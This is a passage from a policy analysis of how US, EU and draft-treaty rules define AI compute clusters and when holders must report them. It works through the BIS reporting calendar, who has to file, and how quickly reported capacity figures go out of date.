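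The phrase is also broad. A chatbot company may answer requests for one product from sites on three continents. Those sites arguably perform a workload together, although they never train a model jointly. A rule aimed at training could limit the test to machines that work on the same training run.

The treaty's definition also has a drafting problem. It begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", which literally includes any 17 H100s in the world. That reading would make the rest of the definition unnecessary, so the intended meaning is presumably narrower.

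| Text | Place | Network | Owner | Joint use | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Single data centre, required | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Not a condition | Not a condition | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| BIS proposal | Not a condition | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Not a condition | Not a condition | Over 10²⁰ operations per second |
| MIRI draft agreement | Same place, sufficient | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, sufficient | Not a condition | Sufficient | Capacity or memory of more than 16 H100s |
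| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | Not a condition | Not a condition | Same ultimate parent | Not a condition | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| S. 4727 | Single, contiguous, adjacent or otherwise connected sites | Not a condition, unless it makes sites "connected" | Not a condition | Not a condition | Over 50 megawatts |
| H.R. 8033 | Single grid connection | Not a condition | Not a condition | Not a condition | Over 50 megawatts |

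### The two towns under each text

The next table applies these texts to the two sites of 60,000 H100s each, assuming the machines within each site share a fast network. For the power thresholds, NVIDIA rates an eight-chip H100 server at about 10 kilowatts, so each site's 7,500 servers would need roughly 75 megawatts.

| Text | Result at 16-bit precision | Result at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
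| Executive Order 14110 | No cluster | Two clusters |
| BIS proposal, if the link between the towns counts | One cluster | One cluster, or two |
| BIS proposal, if the link does not count | No cluster | Two clusters |
| MIRI draft agreement | One cluster | One cluster |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | 120,000 chips added together if one parent owns them | Same |
| S. 4727 | Two data centres, each over the threshold | Same |
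| H.R. 8033 | Two data centres, each over the threshold | Same |

The number of clusters under the BIS proposal is uncertain at 8-bit precision, even if the link between the two sites counts as a connection. Each site alone is a connected set of machines above 10²⁰, and so is the pair. BIS did not limit reporting to the largest connected set, so one careful company might report the pair as one cluster while another lists each site separately.

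The result under the draft treaty is the same at either precision because Total Processing Performance adjusts for the bit length of the numbers. The treaty's aggregation rule makes little difference here, since each site exceeds the limit 3,750 times over. The rule would matter for two laboratories with ten H100s each, which would come under monitoring if they linked their machines.

For ordinary licences, the AI Diffusion Rule capped most countries at 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. One of the two sites would have used up a country's entire allocation, so the company would have needed another authorisation long before it filled either site.

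### Is a long-distance link "data center networking"?

At 16-bit precision, the BIS result depends on whether the fibre between the towns is "data center networking", a phrase BIS did not define. Engineers commonly use it for the network inside a data centre and call the lines between sites "data center interconnect". The executive order had used the same phrase alongside a requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so the company could argue that BIS copied the phrase and kept the order's meaning.

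On the other hand, BIS removed the single-site condition. If long-distance links don't count, removing it changes very little, perhaps only the treatment of campuses with several buildings. The proposal's Federal Register preamble also refers simply to "networking", without the words "data center".

The preamble makes it unclear whether BIS intended the change. In it, BIS says that it included the technical conditions from the executive order, then almost immediately asks for comments on "proposed updated collection parameters". The omission looks deliberate, since the definition that follows differs from the order in both network speed and location. The broader reading therefore seems more likely, but because BIS didn't address links between sites, the company would have had good reason to ask before filing.

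### Can distant sites train a model together?

Epoch AI examined this by designing a training run far larger than any so far. It would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days.

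With data parallelism, each site would keep a copy of the model and process its share of a batch of training data. It would then calculate how the model's weights should change and exchange the result with the other sites. Once every site had the combined result, they would all update their copies and start the next batch.

The exchange must be quick because, in the worst case, the chips sit idle until it finishes. Epoch AI calculated that the chips would spend about five seconds on each batch and allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, which would add at most five days to the run. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but sending the data takes longer. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so neighbouring sites would need links of 6 million Gbit/s to finish in about 220 milliseconds.

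Such links would have about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but they would add little to the project's cost. Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

The link between the two towns is 15,000 times slower than that. Suppose the company wants to train a model with 340 billion parameters on batches of 63 million tokens, the largest batch that DeepSeek-V3 used. At 40% utilisation, the 120,000 H100s would process a batch in about 2.7 seconds. If each site sent 16 bits per parameter, the exchange would then take 13.6 seconds. To keep the delay to 5% of the computing time, the company would need a link about a hundred times faster.

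A link can thus exceed the BIS speed of 300 Gbit/s and still be too slow for this kind of training. That figure makes more sense as a requirement for each machine's connection than for the total between two sites. Other training methods exchange results less often and can use slower links. No single speed will separate the sites that can train together from those that can't, and BIS would have had to revise its figure as methods changed.

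Companies have already pooled some capacity across buildings and sites. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has said it wants to connect large AI data centres in different regions for distributed training. Only the Google example is a full training run of a leading model, and its buildings were close together, so the evidence for pooling across long distances is NVIDIA's test, Microsoft's plans and a convincing calculation.

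Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points where a training run can fail, and the builder needs permits in several jurisdictions. A new training method might also require more communication than the links can carry. OpenAI's Abilene site fits this expectation, since it drew 240 megawatts at the time of Epoch AI's study and 824 megawatts by autumn 2026. Epoch AI thinks companies will pool sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

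Europe may have reason to pool much sooner. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, and the United States about 1.4 million. They describe Europe's clusters as individually too small to train the most advanced models. Pooling could make the existing chips usable for that training.

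They also say that utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one huge one, and they see a political advantage in more countries sharing the benefits of hosting. They recommend that the EU assess its cross-border fibre and that the European AI Office follow developments in distributed training. They expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, counting confirmed and likely projects, and the United States to have at least 19.4 million.

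All of Europe's operating AI capacity at the start of 2026 came to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, barely more than the American threshold for one cluster. If that capacity had been pooled across sites, it would not have qualified as one cluster under a rule that counts only machines at the same site. It probably would not have qualified under a same-owner rule either, because the chips would belong to companies and public bodies in several countries. Only a rule that groups machines by network connection or joint use would have covered it.

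The aggregation rule matters less for the largest American projects. Even the smallest of Epoch AI's 23 imagined sites could perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its holder would have to report it under any of the American definitions. Under a single-site test, officials would receive 23 reports and might not realise that they described one project. A rule could fix this by requiring each holder to list the other sites its machines work with.

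### Who has to file

Up to four companies may be involved with the same machines: a property company that owns the building, a finance company that owns the chips, a cloud provider that runs the service and an AI developer that rents the computing time. BIS put the duty to report a cluster on anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, and a separate duty on anyone conducting a large enough training run. The table shows how those words would probably apply.

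| Party | Likely duty under the BIS proposal | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | None, unless it also holds the chips | Address, power supply |
| Chip owner | Cluster report, because it acquired the chips | Number and type of chips |
| Cloud provider | Cluster report, if it possesses the chips it runs | Network, customers, hours of use |
| Customer | Training report above 10²⁶ operations | The model and the total training compute |

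The uncertain part is who possesses the machines. A cloud provider that leases chips and keeps them in its own racks plainly possesses them, while a customer who reaches them over the internet probably doesn't. It is less clear whether a customer possesses them if it rents a whole site for several years and sends its own engineers to run it.

BIS also defined "knowledge" in the proposal but didn't use the word in any of the duties. BIS therefore didn't specify what a chip owner must report if its tenant has linked the machines to another site without telling the owner. The owner would think its 60,000 chips were below the threshold, when they were part of a cluster of 120,000.

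If the chip owner and the cloud provider both report the two sites, BIS receives two filings for the same 120,000 H100s, and an official who added them up would count 240,000. Executive Order 14110 called for reporting the location of each cluster, which would have helped officials find such duplicates. BIS's required questions do not include location, although BIS could ask about other matters.

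A shared cluster can also go unreported. Suppose two unrelated companies each own and run one site, and they link the sites for a joint project. At 16-bit precision the combined cluster exceeds the threshold, but neither company possesses all of it. BIS defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons", which might cover the joint project. But the duty applied only to individuals and to entities organised under American law, and an informal collaboration might not be such an entity. The simplest solution would be to make every participant report its share and name the others.

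The BIS proposal also didn't cover developers who rent American machines from abroad. The executive order dealt with them separately. According to the Federal Register, it required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models and collect the same information from their foreign resellers.

The AI Diffusion Rule handled divided roles better. If a company seeking standing approval to receive chips couldn't meet all the security requirements itself, it had to tell the U.S. Department of Commerce about the other companies involved and get written assurances from them. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator needed its own approval. Companies that owned and operated a site together were to apply jointly if they wanted approval for a single country. A reporting rule could similarly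 require one filing per cluster, naming every party and its role.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues can divide duties less exactly because it would allow more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would see the machines regardless of who owned them. A government that relies on reports, without regular inspections, has to decide who writes them.

### Counting the training run instead

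A threshold on training compute covers pooled work without defining a cluster, because it counts operations wherever the machines are. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the machines in the two towns would together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. The developer would then have to report under the BIS proposal, even if the link between the towns didn't count and each site had a different owner. The machines would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in two and a half days.

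The developer also has to coordinate the sites, so it knows about all of them, while the owner of one site may see only half of the work.

This advantage disappears if a rule adds a site condition to the training threshold, as the executive order did for foreign cloud customers. Until the Commerce Department chose another test, a provider would have had to report a customer's model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the single-site definition. At 16-bit precision, neither town has such a cluster. A foreign developer could have used the machines in both towns for a year and performed 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations without the provider having to report the model.

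A training threshold still needs a rule about which operations to add together. The executive order's threshold for model developers applied to all the computing power used to train a model. BIS applied its threshold to each "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. Under that definition, training a model and later fine-tuning it could count as one run or two. The order's wording is better because it gives one total for each model. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before their treaty.

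The BIS text is also unclear on how to count computation that supports training without changing the model directly. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt project to go into producing synthetic training data and letting the model attempt tasks, so that the developer can train it on the results. These jobs are easier to spread over distant sites than the main training. If machines in one town produce data and machines in the other train the model on it, it is unclear whether the first town's operations count towards 10²⁶.

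## Filing the first report

Drafters can require a holder to file its first report with the authority at any point between the first plan for a cluster and the first job it runs. An early deadline gives officials time to act but makes holders report plans that they may never carry out. If the deadline is late, officials get an accurate count, but the machines may already have trained a model.

### Five possible starting events

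| Event | What the authority gets | What it costs the filer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Time to ask questions before the company builds, but dates and sizes that may change | Disclosing its strategy and deciding when an idea has become a plan |
| Order for chips | A contract with a date, a quantity and a named supplier | Disclosing a purchase, and correcting the report if it cancels |
| Delivery | Chips at a known address, with serial numbers | Keeping a running count, since chips arrive in batches |
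| First power | A date that the electricity supplier can confirm | Little, apart from separating tests from normal operation |
| First use | Proof that the cluster works | Least, since the company knows exactly what it has |

Officials can check an order against the chip distributor's sales records, which Scher and colleagues list among the tools a government could use to find clusters. But a company with several sites may buy chips before it decides where to install them, so an order for 120,000 chips could become one reportable cluster or three smaller ones.

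If the reporting deadline runs from the first use of new computing capacity, a government that wants warning may get the report too late. A company with a month to file could finish a reportable training run before it reported the capacity.

A rule could require a short notice of the plan and then a full count once the machines are connected, because no single event provides both warning and an accurate count. BIS proposed the early notice but no separate count on completion.

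### The BIS calendar

Under the BIS proposal, which never took effect, companies would have emailed their notices on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have identified the reportable activities the company planned for the next six months. Because that period is twice the gap between notices, officials would have heard about a well-planned cluster three to six months before it passed the threshold.

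BIS would have had no warning of a sudden purchase. A company that decided on 20 July to buy a finished cluster, and took possession in September, would not have had to file a notice until 15 October. The rule text in the Federal Register describes the notice's contents only in terms of planned activities, so it doesn't clearly require the October notice to include the completed purchase. The preamble also includes activities from the quarter just ended, so BIS probably expected companies to report both past and planned activities.

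The preamble also counts the six months from the end of the quarter, while the rule text counts them from the notice. For a notice of 15 April, the period ends on 30 September under the preamble and on 15 October under the rule text. BIS gave the October date as an example in the rule text, so that date is safer to follow.

After receiving the notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to send a corrected version, and another 14 each time the correction was still incomplete. If BIS asked for clarification of an answer, the company would have had seven days to respond and could have asked for more time. BIS mentioned no extension for the other two deadlines and set no deadline for its own replies.

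BIS estimates that all respondents together will spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies file, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. This is little work for a company that can afford a reportable cluster, and such a company is probably more worried about disclosing its plans to an outsider. The Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from publishing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

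### What a first report would contain

BIS repeated in its preamble the three facts about a cluster that Executive Order 14110 required (existence, location and total computing power) but left them out of the topics that its questions had to address. The first three topics match what the order required model developers to report: their training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave.

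The fourth topic covers other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS could have asked about hardware under this topic. But a cloud company that trained no models could have answered "none" to the first three topics, so BIS would have had to write further questions even to learn the cluster's address.

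The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a better list for hardware. Governments would register the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. A company can't give serial numbers for chips it hasn't received, so a report on a planned cluster needs different contents. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers could disclose a training run's expected start and end dates and its expected compute before it begins. The equivalent report for a cluster would give the planned site, the number and type of chips, the expected capacity and the date the company expects to pass the threshold. The company should also state the numerical precision its capacity figure assumes.

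### A site that grows past the threshold

Suppose the BIS rule were in force and a company were building a site in four stages. All the machines share a network that meets the rule's speed threshold, and the company plans each stage well over six months ahead.

| Date | H100s on site | Capacity at 16-bit, operations per second | Capacity at 8-bit, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 45,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
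| June 2027 | 80,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| November 2027 | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| March 2028 | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |

At 16-bit precision, the site crosses 10²⁰ in November 2027. The April notice covers plans only until 15 October, so the company has nothing to file in April. The July notice covers plans until 15 January 2028, which includes the November stage, so the company files its first notice on 15 July 2027. At that point it has 80,000 H100s and is about four months from the threshold. The March 2028 stage is too late for this notice and would go in a later one.

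Four months is enough for the whole exchange if BIS works quickly. If BIS sends its questions on 1 August, the company's answers are due on 31 August. If BIS finds the answers incomplete on 10 September, the company has until 24 September to correct them. If BIS then asks for clarification on 1 October, the company must reply by 8 October, and officials would have a complete file several weeks before the company crosses the threshold.

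Small changes to the plan can move the first notice by a quarter. If the company expected in April to reach the third stage on 10 October, it would have to file in April under the rule text but could wait until July under the preamble. If it expected in July to reach that stage in February 2028, it could wait until October. BIS didn't define "plans", so it is unclear whether a date in an internal forecast counts or only one that the board has approved.

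The question of precision is unsettled and matters more. If capacity is measured at 8-bit precision, the site crosses the threshold in June 2027. The first notice covering June is due on 15 January 2027, before any of the chips have arrived.

A company that trains its own models might have to file even sooner. The first 45,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 65 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. If the company planned to start a training run of that size in March 2027, the notice of 15 October 2026 would have to include it.

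### When does "developing" a cluster begin?

BIS applied the reporting duty to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold, but didn't say when development begins. Development could include ordering chips or putting up the building. The cluster dates so far are based on when the connected machines pass 10²⁰, so the duty could start earlier than those dates.

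Suppose the company starts work in March 2027 on the hall for its third stage. If that work counts as developing the larger cluster, the look-ahead applies to the start of construction. The notice of 15 October 2026 covers March 2027, so the first filing would come nine months earlier than under the narrow reading.

| Assumption | First notice |
|---|---|
| The cluster counts once it passes 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision | 15 July 2027 |
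| The cluster counts once it passes 10²⁰ at 8-bit precision | 15 January 2027 |
| Construction in March 2027 counts as developing the cluster | 15 October 2026 |
| The company starts a training run of over 10²⁶ operations in March 2027 | 15 October 2026 |

The wording partly supports the wide reading. "Developing" normally describes work in progress, and BIS listed it separately from acquiring a cluster and coming into possession of one. But the rule text describes a cluster "having" a maximum above 10²⁰, and a half-built cluster doesn't have that yet. The wide reading also makes the six-month look-ahead oddly long, because companies would have to report plans to start building clusters they might not finish for years.

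The narrow reading seems to fit the calendar better, but a company that relied on it without asking BIS would be taking a risk. Drafters could avoid the problem by naming the event, for example the day the connected machines first exceed the threshold.

A cluster seems to cross the reporting threshold after the chips are delivered, and possibly before anyone switches the machines on. The BIS definition requires a network between the machines, so chips in crates are not a cluster. It also uses theoretical maximum performance, which doesn't depend on whether the machines have been switched on.

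### Clusters that already exist

A new rule also has to address clusters that companies finished before it took effect. Executive Order 14110 applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" one, which plainly includes an existing owner. BIS changed the last verb to "coming into possession", and the owner of a finished cluster could argue that it came into possession before the rule took effect. The preamble says that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to report, so the change was probably unintentional. It could still have exempted some of the largest owners, at least until they expanded.

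Adding the word "possess" and a date for declaring existing clusters would solve this. EU legislators set a similar deadline for existing models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties under the AI Act.

### The EU's two-week notice

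Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Act has no quarterly reporting schedule. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the two-week deadline.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a developer should know that its model will cross the threshold. Companies allocate computing time before a large training run, so they should estimate the model's total training compute before they start. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the two-week reporting period begins as soon as the estimate is made. If it doesn't, the developer should keep tracking the compute it has used and expects to use, including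 for any later training of the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

At the example site, a run on the first 45,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ operations in six and a half days. If the run started on 1 March 2027 and the two-week notice period began only when it passed that threshold, the Commission might not hear of it until 21 March. But a developer that finished its estimate on 1 February would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before the run began. How much warning the Commission gets depends on how early the developer makes its estimate, because the guidelines set no minimum interval before training starts.

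In a brief notice, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes how it calculated it. The guidelines offer one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's architecture. A developer that uses the hardware method would presumably have to describe its chips, but one that uses the architecture method could leave them out. Article 52 therefore can't produce a dependable record of who holds which chips.

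Developers may argue in the notice that their model poses no systemic risk, but they must meet the Act's other duties while the Commission considers the argument. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model without a notice and fine the developer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the power to fine from 2 August 2026. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so a notice under the AI Act is less private than one to BIS would have been.

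### Declarations under the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find all existing clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities and submit its register to the treaty's technical body. It would then submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

The 120 days apply to governments, so companies would have to report well before then. A government that gave companies 30 days would have 90 left to check their reports, look for unreported clusters, and move chips. Scher and colleagues expect officials to find large data centres within days or weeks, but say that moving chips could take longer because the declared facilities may need more room. Large data centres could stay where they are, so the deadline would be hardest to meet for small clusters, which are also the hardest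 to find. A separate, later deadline for moving the chips would be more realistic.

Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval. At the example site, officials would hear about the first 45,000 H100s before they arrived, whereas BIS would not hear until July under the 16-bit reading. The draft sets no minimum quantity, so read literally, the duty applies even when a hobbyist sells a single chip. However, the same article lets people keep small sets of chips outside the monitored facilities.

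The draft forbids governments from splitting up or reassigning chips to avoid the declaration. BIS included no such ban, so a company could have kept each of several unconnected sites just below 10²⁰ and filed nothing about its clusters.

Under the draft, developers must report training runs above 10²² operations before they start. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the operations. The draft doesn't say how many days ahead a developer must report, but American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, so a developer that reports late has to wait. The report is more like a licence application than a notice. It would take far more work than anything BIS or the Commission requests at the outset, but it would let officials stop a run before it began.

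### Reports about someone else's plans

In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed the rule on cloud providers' foreign customers that the executive order had called for. Under that rule, the cloud provider would file the report. The provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, although it isn't the one making the plan.

The duty to report could begin when a customer reserves the chips. A customer who books 45,000 H100s for three months has enough computing time for 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, whatever it tells the provider. If the duty began only when the provider learned that the customer was training a model, the run might be over before anyone had to report it. But with reservations as the trigger, providers would also report customers who only run finished models, and officials would have to ask each of them what the chips were for.

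## Reporting capacity added later

A first report goes out of date when the holder installs more chips. BIS wanted companies to keep reporting after their first notice but described the continuing duty in two different ways. On one reading, a company could nearly double a cluster without telling BIS. Drafters also have to decide what triggers an update, which could be a calendar date, a purchase or a certain amount of growth.

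### Two versions of the BIS update duty

In the preamble to its proposal in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that companies that had completed the January 2024 survey would report "any additions, updates, or changes" since then. A company with nothing new could send a simple notice that nothing had changed. Under this version, companies would report any difference from their last report, however small.

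In the rule text, BIS required a quarterly notice of "applicable activities". For hardware, these are acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold, the same as for a first report. BIS didn't say whether enlarging a cluster that already exceeds the threshold is a new activity, and it set no minimum size for an addition. Only the rule text would have been binding, though a court might have used the preamble to interpret it.

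The company whose site grows from 110,000 H100s to 200,000 in March 2028 could consider whether the 90,000 added H100s exceed the threshold by themselves. They perform 8.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is below the threshold, but 1.8 × 10²⁰ on 8-bit numbers, which is above it. Alternatively, the company could reason that the new machines join the existing network, so it is developing a cluster of 200,000 H100s, which is over the threshold at either precision.

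| Reading | 16-bit precision | 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: any addition, update or change | Report | Report |
| Rule text, counting the whole enlarged cluster | Report | Report |
| Rule text, counting only the added machines | No report | Report |

Wherever the table says "report", the company would list the new stage in its notice of 15 October 2027, because the six-month look-ahead from that date includes March 2028. If it did not list the stage, BIS would still have 110,000 H100s on file when 200,000 were running. If only the added machines counted, the company could avoid reporting at 8-bit precision too, by installing them in two separate batches of 45,000.

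Counting the whole cluster fits the definition better, because BIS defined a cluster by the connections between machines, and new machines become part of the existing cluster once they are connected. But this reading sets no minimum size for an addition, so a company that connects one more server to a large cluster is arguably developing a cluster above the threshold. BIS would send questions after each notice, and a company that builds continuously would have to answer a new round every quarter. That seems tolerable with at most 15 companies filing, and the quarterly schedule would at least combine the small changes into one notice.

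Even if the company reported the expansion, BIS might have to ask for the new total. BIS could have avoided most of this confusion by requiring every holder to state its current capacity on each notification date.

### Seven statements after the last activity

Under the rule text, a company that has filed a notice and then has nothing more to report must affirm that for each of the next seven quarters. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024) describes these affirmations as the way to end the duty to notify.

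Suppose the company finishes its site in March 2028 and plans nothing further. It reports the March stage on 15 April 2028, then sends its first affirmation on 15 July 2028 and its seventh on 15 January 2030. If notices have to cover only planned activities, the company sends its last full notice on 15 January 2028, and the affirmations start and finish a quarter earlier. Any new activity restarts the count, because the seven quarters must be consecutive.

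An affirmation takes the company one email. It lets BIS distinguish a company that has nothing to report from one that forgot to file, and if the company lied, it gives prosecutors a specific statement to test. According to Mayer Brown, the penalties include a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the price of a reportable cluster, so any deterrent would have to come from the risk of prison.

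After January 2030 the company still has 200,000 H100s, but it no longer has to file, because keeping a cluster is not an applicable activity. Under the preamble, however, a company that has filed once keeps filing "for as long as it continues to meet the reporting requirements", and the seven affirmations are only for companies that have stopped meeting them. BIS also wrote in its request for comments that companies "with models or clusters exceeding the technical thresholds" should notify it every quarter. BIS probably wanted owners of large clusters to keep filing but failed to put that in the rule text.

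The preamble and the rule text also differ on what the company affirms. Under the preamble, it affirms that nothing has changed since its last report, while under the rule text it affirms only that it has no applicable activities. A company that had just sold half its chips could truthfully make the second affirmation but not the first.

### How far an old figure can be off

If capacity doubles every *d* months and the latest figures are *t* months old, then:

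true capacity ÷ reported capacity = 2^(t/d)

For growth of 2.5 times a year, *d* is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 9.1 months. That rate comes from a study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and Rahman, whose dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

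Figures are oldest just before the next report arrives. If a company files 15 days after each quarter ends, its figures are 3.5 months old by the time officials receive the next report. If it files annual figures two months after the year ends, they are 14 months old by then.

| Schedule | Greatest age of figures | Understatement at 2.5 times a year | Understatement if capacity doubles every seven months |
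|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, filed after 15 days | 1.5 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Quarterly, filed after 15 days | 3.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Annual, filed after two months | 14 months | 2.9 times | 4 times |

If reports were annual, a country whose government had one million H100-equivalents on file might have 2.9 million by the time the next reports came in.

American proposals on data-centre energy, including H.R. 9183, nevertheless use annual reports. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more. The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027. An annual schedule is easier to defend for this survey because the agency expects about 1,400 filers and wants to replace estimates of electricity use with figures from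 each facility. A government that wanted to know where someone could train a large model would need more recent information.

The formula assumes smooth growth, which is a fair approximation for a national total but a poor one for a single site. A site's record is accurate until a new hall opens, and then it is too low by that hall's entire capacity. In one entry in its log of changes, Epoch AI raised its figure for Lake Mariner from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents, about five times the earlier figure.

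### What a look-ahead period changes

When holders also report their plans, officials can use the planned figure for today's date instead of the last measured one. BIS asked for six months of plans every three months, so officials would always have had a forecast for the current date. An annual report with six months of plans would leave a gap. If a holder filed at the end of February, its plans would run out at the end of August, six months before the next report. If capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, including those plans would reduce the largest understatement from a factor of 2.9 to 1.6, provided everything went to plan.

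Some growth won't be in the plans. If a report includes a share *p* of the growth that then takes place, the remaining error is:

2^(t/d) ÷ [1 + p × (2^(t/d) − 1)]

With quarterly reports that capture four-fifths of the growth, the largest understatement falls from about 1.31 times to 1.05.

New Carlisle, a site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is an example of how this might work. The capacities below come from Epoch AI and its log. The last two columns show what officials would have had on file under the quarterly and annual schedules in the previous table if Amazon had reported only its actual capacity.

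| Date | Actual capacity, H100-equivalents | Latest quarterly figure | Latest annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | 300,000 | None | None |
| 14 January 2026 | 470,000 | 300,000 | None |
| 14 April 2026 | 690,000 | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| 20 October 2026 | 820,000 | 690,000 | 470,000 |

Under the annual schedule, officials would have had no figure for New Carlisle until the end of February 2026, eight months after it reached about three times the BIS threshold. That error is undefined under the formula, which would require dividing by zero.

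A look-ahead would have shown the site much earlier, but perhaps with the wrong dates. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100-equivalents on 21 June 2026, but logged the increase on 19 October. An official who relied on the June date would have overstated the site's capacity by about a fifth for four months. Amazon presumably knows its own schedule better than an outside research group.

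Forecasts of a site's capacity can also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's later table put the site at 560,000 in April and forecast 1.1 million for July, though the site could still have reached 1.4 million by December.

These dates are uncertain. Epoch AI updates its timelines when new permits or satellite images appear, and it dates each milestone to the earliest day it expects the site to have reached that level. It generates its log automatically, and the recent increases at Abilene and Lake Mariner have exactly the dates forecast in the older table, so those entries may show only that a planned date had passed. Officials would make the same mistake if they counted planned chips as installed, so each report should list running and planned capacity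 separately.

### Choosing what triggers an update

Fixed dates are the simplest trigger, since everyone knows when to file and small additions are combined in one report. The dates could be more frequent than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim export rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent chips abroad, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but US-based companies can receive them without one if certain reports are filed.

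According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipients must file those reports monthly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. Either way, the duty comes from an exemption for shipments to five countries and wouldn't produce an inventory of clusters. BIS also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in this rule, so Pillsbury's advice to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule is out of date.

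Requiring a report within, say, 14 days of each change gives officials newer information, but it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Epoch AI recorded two increases of 100,800 B300 chips each at Abilene. If the chips came in racks of 72, each increase was 1,400 racks, and a rule with no minimum size could require 1,400 reports, one for each rack. If the deadline instead ran from the end of a building stage, the company could delay reporting by saying the stage was unfinished.

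A percentage step solves that problem by requiring an update only when capacity has grown by, for example, 25% since the last report. A holder growing 2.5 times a year would file about four times a year. The rule has to compare total capacity with the last reported figure, because otherwise a company could make four purchases of 20% each and double its capacity without filing. A percentage step also lets the largest holders add a lot of capacity without reporting it. Abilene has just over a million H100-equivalents and could add about 250,000, or two and a half times the BIS threshold, before reaching the step. The rule could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit and requiring a report at whichever comes first.

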